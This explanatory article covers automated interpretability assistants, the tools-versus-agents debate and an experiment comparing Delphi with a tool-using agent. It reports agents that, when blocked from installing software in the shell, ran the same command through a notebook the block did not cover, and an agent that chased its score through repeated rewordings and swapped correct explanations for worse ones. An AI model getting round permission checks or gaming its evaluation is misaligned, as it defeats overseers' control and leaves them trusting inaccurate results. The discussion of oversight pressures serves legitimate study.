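# Competitive pressure to replace narrow interpretability assistants with autonomous research agents

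## Interpretability assistants and how much they do on their own

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour by what happens inside it. Developers specify how a neural network learns but not what it learns, so even they may not know which internal steps led a language model to a good answer. Working out those steps by hand is slow, and since 2023 researchers have passed parts of the job to other AI systems. Some of these assistants only write a one-line label, while others write their own code and run a series of experiments.

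### Recording, explaining and testing

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer takes as input a running total of numbers, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it. The numbers the network computes while processing an input are called activations, and a researcher with access to the model can record them.

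A neuron is a single unit of the network, with one activation per token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an easy case in which a neuron's activation is large at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and turning the neuron up or down shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things. Real neurons often respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in the activations, usually spread over many neurons, that track one recognisable concept. A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to split activations into many features, few of them active at once. An SAE can produce hundreds of thousands of features for a single layer, all unlabelled.

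EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, uses the example of a feature that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A researcher who collects the passages where this feature fires most strongly will find "stop" in all of them, and may propose the label "the word stop". Changing the input to "the bus will stop here" shows that this label is too broad, because the word is present but the feature does not fire. The label covers all the text that activates the feature, but also a good deal that does not. EleutherAI therefore treats an explanation as a classifier that should separate activating text from other text.

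Another kind of test changes the model's internals. In steering, a researcher adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model is writing and observes how the text changes. Barez and colleagues give the example of a medical chatbot that drops sound advice as soon as the patient objects. The researcher writes pairs of inputs, one that keeps to an honest assessment and one that gives way, and records each input's activations at the last token in a chosen layer. The average difference within the pairs is the steering vector *v*. Adding α·*v* to the residual stream at that layer at every step of the reply, where α sets the strength, should make the chatbot keep to its advice more often. Barez and colleagues caution that such vectors often lose their effect on related tasks.

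A circuit is a set of model parts, such as features or neurons, that together produce some behaviour, along with the paths by which information moves between them. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the small language model GPT-2 continues with "Mary". *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) discusses a published account of this behaviour that names 18 attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. Researchers check what one head contributes through activation patching, in which they replace its output with the output it gave on a different sentence and see how the prediction changes.

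Researchers repeat this loop many times for a single feature or head. Assistants differ greatly in how much of the loop they take over and whether they decide what to try next.

### Five levels of autonomy

Haklay and colleagues describe a range that runs from fixed one-shot workflows to fully autonomous agents. It divides fairly naturally into five levels.

The least autonomous assistants are single-pass labellers. Delphi, EleutherAI's software library for explaining SAE features, gives a language model a batch of passages that activate one feature. The model reads them once and writes a short description, such as "The phrase 'so far'". To score the description, Delphi gives it to a language model and asks which sentences would activate the feature, and whether the highlighted tokens in a passage are the ones that activate it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* (2024) used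 this framework on features from several models and several kinds of SAE. The labelling model cannot request more passages or test sentences of its own.

An activation oracle is a language model that researchers have trained further to answer questions in plain words about another model's activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) describes how it works. The user runs the target model on some text, copies its residual-stream activations at one or more tokens, usually from a layer somewhat past the middle, and types a question, such as why the model is about to abandon its line of reasoning. The software scales the copied activations to match the size of the oracle's own and adds them in after the oracle's second layer. The oracle then writes its answer as it would write any other text.

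Adam Karvonen and colleagues published the original training recipe in 2025. It mixes questions and answers about a prompt that the target model has read, yes-or-no classification tasks, and an exercise in which the oracle predicts the tokens that came before or after the activations. An oracle trained this way can take a shortcut called text inversion, in which it reconstructs the surrounding text from the activations and answers from that. The user then learns only what they could have learned by reading the text. Bauer and colleagues tried to prevent this with new training questions. They had another model split the target's written reasoning in two and ask questions about the later part that would be hard to answer from the earlier text but might be answerable from the earlier activations. Their oracles still often invent details, though users can ask the same question several times and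 keep the answers that recur. Barez and colleagues list models that describe activations in words among the methods best suited to suggesting hypotheses, which someone then has to check by intervening on the model being studied.

A constrained agent does some of that checking itself. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small general model from Anthropic, a fixed set of tools and one SAE feature at a time. The agent could fetch strong and weak examples, write sentences that should or should not activate the feature, steer the model with it, score a draft explanation and save notes. In one run, the feature first seemed to represent "video". The agent wrote sentences about music videos, found that they did not activate the feature, and narrowed its explanation to recorded evidence. The output is an explanation and a transcript of the tool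 calls that led to it.

Parkhamchuk and Payne considered giving the agent a Jupyter notebook instead, where code runs piece by piece and earlier results stay in memory. They decided against it because cost was already a concern at $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, they expected free-form code to be slower and harder to debug, and fixing the failures they were targeting required particular kinds of evidence rather than arbitrary computation.

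*You and Your Research Agent* (2025), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes Scribe, a general frontier model that can type commands in a shell and write and run its own code in a notebook. In one test, Goodfire's researchers supplied example code that loads Evo 2 (a model of DNA), an SAE and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and asked for "interesting SAE features" related to known biology. Scribe chose its own analysis and returned a figure of candidates. Human researchers had already found one of them, a feature that fires on ribosomal RNA, and reported it in the Evo 2 paper. In another test, Scribe steered an image generator using the difference between activations for smiling and frowning faces.

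Scribe began as a copilot, with the researcher and the agent taking turns as they discussed the work and wrote a few pieces of code. Goodfire then built a fifth-level version, which runs experiments without supervision so that a researcher can start many at once. The input may be one open question that goes to several agents, or a list of follow-ups that a model proposed after reading an initial result. The agents produce many notebooks, and another agent may add comments on errors it finds in them. If several agents reach the same conclusion, Goodfire counts that as replication. If they take different routes, one useful result is enough to justify the effort. People still have to read the notebooks, and Goodfire names human verification as the main bottleneck. The company now also sells a research-agent platform, Silico, which according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*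 started as an internal tool and costs business customers $1,000 a month per seat.

### Training, permitted actions and approval

Whether an interpretability assistant is a tool or an agent involves three separate questions: how broadly developers trained the underlying model, what the system may do, and whether a person approves its steps.

An assistant's level of autonomy depends less on how broadly its model was trained than one might expect. Delphi and Scribe both run on general language models, and Delphi is narrow only because it gives its model a narrow task. Of the three, only the activation oracle has specialised training, but its users can ask it anything about the activations.

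What an interpretability assistant is allowed to do often depends on how it is configured. Haklay and colleagues built two systems on the same general model, Claude Opus 4.1, to explain the components of circuits. One receives a batch of finished experimental results in its prompt and answers in a single pass. The other can call four tools, including activation patching and the logit lens, which shows the words a model favours at an intermediate layer. It proposes three to five hypotheses per round and uses them to choose its next experiments, making about 14 tool calls per component on average. Seer, a software framework for interpretability agents, has one mode that gives the agent the whole notebook and another that gives it only the functions the researcher has exposed.

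A narrow assistant can run with less human approval than a more capable one. Nobody approves each of Delphi's labels, and doing so would be impossible for millions of features, so by this measure Delphi runs with less supervision than Scribe did as a copilot. Barez and colleagues propose a later check in which experts review a random sample of automated explanations, say 5%, without knowing which ones the software has flagged. Permission checks can also fail if they don't cover every way an agent can take an action. Goodfire's researchers saw agents try to install software from the shell, get blocked, and then run the same command through the notebook, which the block did not cover.

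*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes InterpAgent, a team of agents that has a programming environment and no fixed workflow but only finds and explains features. A supervising agent directs two others that share a Python environment. In the paper's example, a user asks for features related to Spanish. One agent looks for features whose activations distinguish Spanish prompts from others. The other takes the best candidate, writes twelve sentences that should activate it and twelve matched ones that should not, and revises the explanation until it reads "Spanish verb forms expressing desire".

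| System | Training of the model | What it may do | Approval while it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | General | Read examples, write one label | None for single labels |
| Activation oracle | Specialised | Answer a question about activations | The user puts each question |
| Haiku 4.5 feature agent | General | Use a fixed menu of tools | None within a feature |
| InterpAgent | General | Run Python tools to find and explain features | None within a request |
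| Scribe as copilot | General | Run any code | The researcher takes turns with it |
| Scribe, unsupervised version | General | Run any code | None until someone reads the notebook |

### From the early systems to the present ones

The single-pass labeller goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), a project at OpenAI. GPT-4 read passages along with one neuron's activations on them and wrote an explanation of the neuron. It then used only that explanation to simulate the neuron's activations on text, and the team scored the explanation by how closely the simulated activations matched the real ones. They did this for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. In its announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that the method described what activates a neuron but not how the neuron affects the output. It hoped for models that would form and test hypotheses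 "just as an interpretability researcher would".

A year later, *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced something close to that for image models. The system, MAIA, is a model that handles both images and text. It writes short programs to generate or edit pictures, feeds them to a neuron and revises its hypothesis about the neuron based on the activations. MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* quotes Rott Shaham describing the goal as "an AI researcher that can conduct interpretability experiments autonomously".

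Researchers are still working on both lines. Delphi took over the labelling of language-model features, and researchers are still fixing problems in that kind of pipeline. *DECODE* (2026) gives experts an interface for diagnosing faulty SAE labels, which one of them had previously done in spreadsheets. *From Input to Output* (2026) replaces the single pass with an agent that examines both what activates a feature and what the feature does to the output. The agent saves successful revisions as skills for later features. On the image side, *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) reworked MAIA's interface so that a newer model could write code more freely. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses MAIA within a larger system to label visual concepts, with a prompt that lists the permitted calls and an instruction to conclude after 25 rounds.

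In 2026 researchers use assistants at every level of autonomy, and nothing technical stops a research group from giving its labelling jobs to an agent with a notebook. According to an older argument about AI in general, tools give way to agents because agents are more useful. If the more autonomous assistants turn out to perform better at interpretability, will researchers keep using the narrower ones?

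## The argument that tools become agents, applied to interpretability

The idea that tools give way to agents comes from a debate about AI in general that began around 2011, more than a decade before researchers used GPT-4 to label neurons. The participants mostly asked whether a very capable AI would be dangerous, and whether building an AI that only gives advice would avoid the danger. Holden Karnofsky and Gwern Branwen made the two best-known cases, but neither was writing about interpretability. Applying their arguments to it takes some inference, and some steps carry over better than others.

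### Karnofsky's case for tools

In 2012 Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group that hoped to design safe advanced AI. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the part of his critique about tools. His main example was Google Maps, which scores several routes on distance and likely traffic and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky saw no reason for such software to trick anyone, because it isn't trying to bring anything about.

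Karnofsky then described the difference as two short sets of instructions. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including A's likely consequences and alternatives, while an agent carries out A. He thought programmers could separate the calculation from the execution in nearly all existing software, and he expected the same of very capable AI. People could then have most of the benefit of such a system while inspecting its reasoning and making the decisions themselves.

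One objection was that a tool needs data, and collecting data is a kind of action. Karnofsky answered that the tool could treat its data as fixed, or use a small, predetermined set of safe actions to collect more. If it needed anything else, it could explain what to collect and why, and a person would decide.

This exchange matters for interpretability because almost every action there collects data. An assistant that patches an attention head or steers a model with a feature gathers evidence about a frozen network. By Karnofsky's definition, Delphi is a tool, since it only writes descriptions. The Claude Haiku 4.5 agent with its fixed menu of functions fits his exception for predetermined actions. Scribe is an agent when it runs unsupervised, because it can execute any code it writes, including code unrelated to the network under study.

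Karnofsky also wrote that developers could give a tool more autonomy over time by letting it skip a particular step of human review once it was clear that the step worked as intended. This is already a path from tools to agents, and its key condition is that evidence comes first. Some people objected that rivals would build agents anyway to get ahead. Karnofsky answered that a programmer who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of "shortsighted greed", and that the remedy was security measures to stop such launches.

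Karnofsky later gave the tool-agent distinction less weight in one respect. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) recalled assuming that AI experts had good reasons not to worry about the values of advanced AI, and that the distinction was probably one of them. He stopped believing this after getting to know the field. His change of mind was about what experts thought, so it leaves open whether tools would be useful enough to satisfy their users.

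### The human step and the limit on speed

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that they would not be. The "want" in the title is a figure of speech for pressure from users and competitors. Gwern's argument has an economic half and a half about intelligence, and the economic half rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when one of its steps gets faster. If a step takes a fraction *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by

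1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

The result never exceeds 1/(1 − *p*), however large *s* becomes. Gwern's example is a trading firm whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision. Improving the algorithm can never make the firm trade more than twice as fast.

Suppose an interpretability study takes ten hours, with six spent running experiments and four spent on a researcher's review of the code, results and conclusion. These made-up numbers illustrate how the pressure builds.

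| Experiments | Human review | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 4 hours | 10 hours | 1 |
| 6 hours | 2 hours | 8 hours | 1.25 |
| 0.6 hours | 4 hours | 4.6 hours | 2.2 |
| 0 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours | 2.5 |
| 0 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours | 5 |
| 0 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour | 10 |

If a study takes six hours of experiments and four hours of review, an agent that does the experiments ten times faster makes the whole study about 2.2 times faster. An agent that does them instantly makes it 2.5 times faster, and any further speedup has to come from the review. Running agents in parallel doesn't change this, since a researcher with 40 hours a week can still review only ten studies.

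Cutting the review also becomes more tempting as the agent improves. Halving it raises output by a quarter when experiments take six hours, and doubles output when they take no time. Gwern argues more generally that the gain from replacing the human grows as the AI gets better, until it may justify using an AI that is worse in many respects but faster or cheaper.

Jan Leike, who worked at OpenAI on alignment (the problem of making AI systems act as people intend), applied similar arithmetic to research. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), he expected AI to take over one type of task after another rather than one employee's job after another. To get a great deal of research from the system, he said, one would want AI to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, which would multiply output by up to a thousand. In the ten-hour study, if tasks are measured by the time they take, a person would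 have six minutes or 36 seconds of work left. Nobody can check ten hours of experiments in six minutes, so by that stage the team has either dropped the review or handed most of it to another AI system.

The review is also the main protection against wrong explanations. A researcher who reads the notebook can notice that a label is too broad, that an activation oracle has reconstructed the text instead of reading anything deeper, or that a steering effect disappears on a related task. So the work where automation could still save the most time is also where researchers catch mistakes.

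Teams can shorten the review without abandoning it. The random sampling that Barez and colleagues propose suits large batches of similar outputs, such as feature labels. It works badly for single studies that each address a different question, because one sound study is little evidence about the next. Teams can also have AI help with the checking. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which Leike wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, reports that a model trained to criticise summaries helped people find 50% more flaws in them on average. This doesn't show that reviewers can find the old number of flaws in less time. Leike, Schulman and Wu also warn that AI help with evaluation could amplify subtle biases or inconsistencies in the assistant.

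### Whether a human reviewer keeps adding value

Gwern doubts that human review will stay useful for long. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the human players mainly picked among moves that several programs suggested. Gwern says that by about 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and that people now contribute mostly by preparing openings. He adds that overseers lose their skills when they stop doing the work, like drivers who follow their navigation system without thinking.

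The loss of skill could plausibly happen in interpretability too. A researcher who hasn't patched an attention head in a year will probably be a worse judge of an agent's patching. The rest of the chess story depends on quick, undisputed results, which interpretability mostly lacks. Anyone could see when teams lost because of the human, so players knew when to step back. But a wrong account of a feature may sit in a paper for years, or support a claim that a model is safe, without anyone noticing.

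Without the missing result, nobody can show that human reviewers have become useless, so there is less reason to remove them. But a team that does remove them will see the hours saved at once and won't see the resulting errors. A trading firm with a bad algorithm loses money within minutes, and competitors punish it, so an interpretability team could keep using worse agents for longer than a trading firm could.

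Gwern also says that people want outcomes more than advice. Drivers, for example, care more about arriving than about getting directions. Whether this holds for interpretability depends on what the user wants. Someone who needs 300,000 feature labels for a search index wants them finished and doesn't want to read them all. Someone who has to decide whether a model is deceiving its users wants grounds for the decision, so reading the evidence is a large part of the study's purpose. The pressure to take humans out of the process should be much stronger in the first case.

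Gwern qualifies this half of the argument. He says unusual circumstances, legal regulation, fear of rare disasters, and worry about many systems failing at once may slow or stop the adoption of agents. But he thinks the pressure will remain, and he expects users to prefer agents unless they are "considerably worse". The fear of disasters is relevant to interpretability because an agent that studies a frontier model may have shell access to the machines that hold it.

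### Choosing what to compute and which data to gather

The less intuitive half of Gwern's argument is that agents will be better at answering questions, as well as faster at acting on the answers, because a system that chooses its own computations and data learns more from the same effort. He draws examples from every level of machine learning. Attention mechanisms let a network concentrate on the relevant parts of an input. Other networks decide how long to keep computing, so they can do more computation on hard cases. In active learning, a model chooses the examples whose labels would teach it most. Statisticians have long known that experiments can benefit in a similar way. A trial that stops when the answer is clear often needs a fraction of the subjects, and a design that takes more measurements of the uncertain cases can gain 50% or more over one that splits them equally.

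The active-learning result shows why. On a toy problem, a learner that chooses its own examples needs on the order of log(1/ε) labels to reduce its error to ε, rather than on the order of 1/ε. Suppose a researcher wants to find the steering strength α at which the medical chatbot stops giving in when a patient objects. To find this threshold to within a hundredth of the possible range, a fixed plan tests about 100 evenly spaced strengths. An adaptive plan repeatedly tests the middle of the range that still contains the threshold, and needs only seven tests. This advantage depends on a single clean threshold and little noise, and real steering is messier.

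Gwern explains the gain by noting that most data points are far from any boundary, so collecting more of them adds little information. EleutherAI's "stop" feature, which Gwern's essay doesn't discuss, illustrates this. A hundred more of its strongest passages would leave the label "the word stop" looking correct, but the one sentence about the bus refutes it. Delphi's labelling model can't write that sentence, but an agent that can write its own test sentences may think of it.

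This is a good argument for letting an assistant react to its results, but a weaker one for full autonomy. The search for α needs only a ten-line script, and the Haiku feature agent can write test sentences without a notebook. One of Gwern's own examples suggests how the gains might diminish. If *n* customers each join a queue at random, the longest expected delay grows like log *n* / log log *n*. If each looks at two queues and joins the shorter, it grows only like log log *n*. Looking at *d* queues divides this by log *d*, so going from two queues to four only halves it. Nearly all the benefit comes from having any choice at all. By analogy, an interpretability assistant might improve most when it goes from a single pass to a handful of tools, and less when it goes from there to free-form code. Queues are very different from neural networks, and only experiments can show whether the pattern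 holds.

Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build, can need far more computation to train, and may use data to learn the extra flexibility instead of the task. But he expects agents' advantage to widen as computing power and data sets grow.

### An agent that can always act as a tool

Gwern also gives what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can always match or exceed a tool. An agent can decline to act and only report, in which case it is a tool. It therefore does as well as a tool when actions don't help, and better when they do.

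In symbols, let *T* be the set of strategies open to the tool and *A* the set open to the agent, and let *V*(π) be how well strategy π does on the task. Every strategy in *T* is also in *A*, so

max over *A* of *V*(π) ≥ max over *T* of *V*(π).

The inequality compares the best strategy in each set, but an actual agent follows the strategy its training and prompt have given it, which may be much worse than the best one. Gwern's proviso addresses this gap by requiring that the agent have enough data to learn to stop acting where action is useless, and a long enough horizon to benefit from exploring where action is useful. Interpretability agents can fail to meet the first condition. In one experiment, an agent made its explanation worse by continuing to work on it.

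The step from *T* to *A* also fails when the two systems have different abilities. If Delphi and an agent run on the same general model, the agent could do everything that Delphi does. But an activation oracle's specialised training gives it an ability that a general agent with a notebook lacks, so the oracle's answers are outside the agent's set of strategies. The agent can get them only if someone lets it call the oracle or if it trains an oracle of its own. In the first case, the narrow system remains in use as one of the agent's tools.

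### Tools whose best advice is to become agents

Stuart Armstrong makes a separate argument in *Tools want to become agents*. When someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the available resources, one of those resources is the AI itself, possibly the most capable one. For almost any goal, the best plan will therefore include turning the AI into an agent that pursues it. The plan might not state this explicitly. It might just have people consult the tool constantly and always do what it recommends.

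Commenters objected that a tool with a bounded task has no reason to go beyond it, just as Google Maps doesn't give directions to Timbuktu when asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells. Armstrong replied that a tool can suggest one plan and stop as instructed, but that plan can still make it an agent. He claimed only that the argument works in a toy setting, and said working out how far it generalises would be a much longer project.

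A mild version of this could happen in interpretability without a scheming planner. A researcher who asks a capable model how to explain a hundred thousand features by Friday will very likely get a plan in which copies of a model write the explanations. Goodfire's researchers already give agents lists of follow-up experiments that a model wrote. Another commenter on Armstrong's post asked how anyone would stop people from making a tool more agent-like when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". This gradual change seems the likelier route for an interpretability team, which might allow one more function, then code execution, then overnight runs, with a sensible reason each time.

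### Specialisation, services and narrower systems

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, answered Gwern by saying that tools and agents specialise more than they compete. In his view, a model's intelligence grows with the computation used to train it, and predicting a fixed body of data uses that computation efficiently, because a model that had to act and wait for a reward at each step could never get through as much training. He described chatbots of the GPT-3.5 generation as an "intelligence forklift" with a light adapter on top. The forklift was the next-word predictor, which took 99.9% of the computation.

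Barak accepted that tools alone would not bring the same economic benefits as agents, and he did not claim that agents would be useless or that nobody would build them. His argument is about where an agent's ability comes from. It implies that if the expensive part of both Delphi and Scribe is the same general model, a research group can switch from one to the other by changing a prompt and some permissions. That makes it easy to drop a narrow assistant, but also to keep one running for the jobs it does well, so Barak's argument does little to show which will happen.

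Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) gives the fullest alternative to a world of general agents. Drexler expects advanced AI to take the form of many services that together can do everything a general agent could. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler uses biomedical research as a case study. Different systems would develop techniques, model biological processes, run experiments and compare proposals, while people directed the work. He finds it hard to imagine developers treating all of this as one task for one generic system to learn.

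Drexler agrees that competition will lead people to hand some decisions to AI, such as those in missile guidance and financial trading, where a slow response loses. He argues that strategic decisions differ because the stakes are higher, the criteria are vaguer and there is more time. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a person can choose among them quickly. In engineering design, he even considers human oversight a source of value, since finding out what people want is part of the job.

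Drexler's distinction between tactical and strategic decisions suggests a division of labour for interpretability, although he doesn't draw it himself. An agent can make tactical decisions, such as which head to patch next, hundreds of times a day. People would make the strategic ones, such as which behaviour to study and whether the evidence is good enough to rely on. Drexler's reason for automating tactics applies only partly here, because the network doesn't change while the researcher thinks. The time pressure in interpretability comes from the number of features and from the release of new models before anyone has understood the old ones. The number of features is a reason to automate the tactical work, but release dates also affect the strategic decisions, because they can leave people little time to weigh the evidence.

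Drexler's services and Gwern's agents are also closer than they first appear. Drexler sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and he expects people to build general agents unless something actively prevents it. When he revisited the report in 2023, after language models had arrived, he accepted that one general technology could provide many of the services he had assigned to specialised systems. He thought it could still be confined to focused roles, much as Delphi confines a general model to writing labels.

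Leike's 2022 position looks like the most direct support for narrow assistants. He wrote with Schulman and Wu that alignment research needs only "narrower" AI systems with human-level ability in the relevant domains, and that such systems should be easier to align than general-purpose systems or systems much smarter than people. They added that this research doesn't require unrestricted internet access, and that language models as they come out of training "aren't independent agents".

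The full OpenAI text is about narrowness of subject and contains little argument against autonomy. Leike, Schulman and Wu want AI systems eventually to "conceive, implement, study, and develop" alignment techniques, with people moving from producing research to reviewing it. A system that did this for interpretability would be an autonomous research agent, even if it knew little about chemistry or law. The three justify handing over the work by arguing that evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it. If that is true of interpretability, the four hours of review in the example could be cut considerably without much loss, but otherwise people would be approving work they can't judge. They also worry that the least capable models able to help with alignment may already be too dangerous to use unless they are well aligned.

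Research groups may not choose narrower systems even if they are good enough. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web supplement to their 2025 book on AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that developers build agents because users want them and investors are excited about them. They cite Sam Altman of OpenAI, who wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year, and agent announcements from Microsoft, xAI and Google. Company announcements are better evidence of what firms hope to sell than of what customers find useful. They still matter to interpretability because it is far too small a market to influence the design of frontier models. If developers train those models to act as agents for programmers and office workers, interpretability teams get capable agents at no development cost, whereas somebody has to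 build and maintain each specialist assistant.

### Three predictions that experiments and practice can test

*When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports on an expert workshop in July 2025. It describes some observers who see AI's growing role at the leading companies as a step towards fully automated research, and others who see a mundane extension of existing software. Heavy use of AI in research does not by itself show who is right, because both groups are interpreting the same trend. The argument that tools become agents has more specific consequences for interpretability.

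Agents should match or beat fixed assistants on the same task. This follows from Gwern's claim about choosing one's own data and his proof that an agent can always fall back on acting as a tool. A fair test would give both systems the same model and target, and score them by something other than how convincing their explanations sound. A tie would favor the fixed assistant, because it is usually cheaper. At the $0.39 to $1.70 per feature that Parkhamchuk and Payne paid for their agent, 300,000 features would cost between $117,000 and $510,000. If agents did clearly worse, that would suggest that they haven't learned when to stop, and that this proviso matters more than the proof.

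The stronger conclusion, that narrow assistants will disappear, requires that specialist tools add little to a general agent. Gwern's argument doesn't require this, since he counts the use of external software among a good agent's skills. If an agent with an activation oracle does much better than the same agent without one, oracles have a future as parts of larger systems, roughly as Drexler would expect. If the oracle adds little, the agent may be finding the same information by other means, or it may be using the oracle badly. Only the first would make the oracle dispensable, so an experiment has to distinguish between them.

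**Amdahl's law suggests that teams short of time and staff will move to agents even when their checking lags behind.** On Karnofsky's path to autonomy, teams drop a review step after they have evidence that it is safe to do so, whereas under the economic pressure Gwern describes, they would drop it when it becomes the slowest part of the job. Output growing faster than the hours people spend reading it, particularly just before a model release, would support the prediction. A team that limited its agents to what its researchers could check, and kept to that limit under a deadline, would be evidence against it.

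## Experiments that compare fixed assistants with agents on the same task

Parkhamchuk and Payne came close to a fair test of Gwern's claim in the autumn 2025 round of SPAR, a mentoring programme for alignment research. They compared Delphi with their tool-using agent on SAE features from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote and scored both sets of explanations. The two systems scored about the same.

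### How Delphi labels a feature, and where it fails

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024), the Delphi software first runs the target model over about 10 million tokens of text and records where each feature activates. The labelling model then reads 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed. Two tests score its label, detection on whole passages and fuzzing on highlighted tokens.

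The quality of a label depends heavily on which passages the labelling model reads. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from the passages that most strongly activate a feature tend to be concise but miss its weaker activations. Labels written from passages sampled evenly across the range of activation strengths were sometimes too broad to be informative. A person chooses the sampling method once for the whole dictionary (the full set of an SAE's features), and the labelling model can't change it for a feature where it works badly.

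Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's labels by hand for the first 50 features of one SAE. A good explanation had to cover most of the feature's activations in a sentence or two, hold up in edge cases, have clear boundaries and mention any clear effect on the model's output. Nineteen of the 50 explanations (38%) failed at least one of these criteria. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be about 26% to 52%.

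Seven of the failed labels were too broad or too narrow. Another seven described the input text when the feature was about the next word. Three were correct but hard to use, including an 89-word list of weekdays and time ranges where "temporal information in formal event announcements" would have been enough. The last two were false. Delphi described one feature as detecting short substrings, but it fires on tokens that end in "u".

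The seven features about the next word show a limit of the pipeline. Detection and fuzzing test only where a feature activates, so a label can score well on both and still miss how the feature affects the model's output. Paulo and colleagues had already found a feature that makes a model write words related to reputation but has no simple pattern in its inputs, and they proposed a separate score for such cases, based on steering.

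### Scores on 27 features

The agent had tools that addressed these failures. For example, it could look up the words a feature promotes when the feature was about the next word. The most useful tool let it write test sentences, pairs of inputs that differ only in the supposed trigger, and inputs designed to break the explanation.

Parkhamchuk and Payne then scored three sets of explanations for 27 features. Interpretability researchers wrote the third set, using prompt tests and steering on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. The embedding score in the table measures whether an explanation is closer in meaning to passages that activate the feature than to other passages.

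| Explanations by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

A gap of 2.2 points on 27 features is too small to show that Delphi is better, and each system scored higher on 13 of them. Their scores also had a correlation of 0.81 across features. The agent did slightly better on the five features whose activation was most concentrated on a single token (91.6% against 89.5%), but these are also the easiest to label.

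The human experts averaged 67.6% across all three scores, compared with 82% and 84% for the two systems. The post's summary gives 58% for the experts, but that is their detection score alone. Their average was still well below both systems', even though they had every tool the agent had and wrote their explanations to meet the five criteria.

### Why careful explanations scored badly

Feature 1 shows what went wrong. The experts wrote that it activates on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection, while the experts' scored 59%. The experts' label covers more cases but was harder for Haiku to apply.

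Parkhamchuk and Payne trace this to the weaker activations, which make up more than 98% of the total. The strongest activations often suggest a simple pattern, but the rest are much noisier. An explanation that accounts for the noise needs qualifications, and these confuse a model that has to sort passages into two groups. For feature 7, which involves grammatical words used in unusual ways, the human explanation scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing, although it had held up in manual tests. Random guessing should score about 50%, so the explanation must have led Haiku to wrong answers fairly consistently.

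The experts also scored lower than Delphi when they were right about a feature's purpose. They explained feature 11 as predicting that the next word will relate to applications, which scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. About 15% of the features that Parkhamchuk and Payne examined were of this kind, and they judged that every automated method explained these features wrongly.

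They suggest that the SAE limits the scores, because many features mix several patterns and have no accurate one-sentence explanation. The best score from any method did fall from 91.6% on the most concentrated features to 76.7% on the most diffuse. But the human results suggest that the scorer limits the scores at least as much. If features were the only problem, explanations that passed manual tests wouldn't score below chance. The cause matters for the argument about agents because a poor SAE would leave an agent little to improve, whereas a poor scorer could hide an agent's improvement.

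Other ways of scoring don't agree closely with Delphi's either. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.61 between combined detection and fuzzing scores and scores from the simulation method that OpenAI introduced in 2023. Two labellers a couple of points apart on one measure could easily rank in the opposite order on the other.

### Why the agent chased its score

Parkhamchuk and Payne let the agent score its drafts as it worked. On feature 7, it ran five rounds of tests on four theories, then tried 45 rewordings of its explanation in a row without gathering more evidence, for a gain of about 2%. It rarely used the steering tool, which they had built for features like feature 11, because steering results could not raise a detection or fuzzing score. As they revised the agent's instructions, its explanations became more like Delphi's, which scored well.

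In several runs the agent found a correct explanation and then replaced it with a worse one. Gwern's proof assumes that an agent has learned when to stop, but this one often didn't stop in time. The problem was worse in long runs of 60,000 to 350,000 tokens, because the agent left early findings out of its account unless it had saved them as notes.

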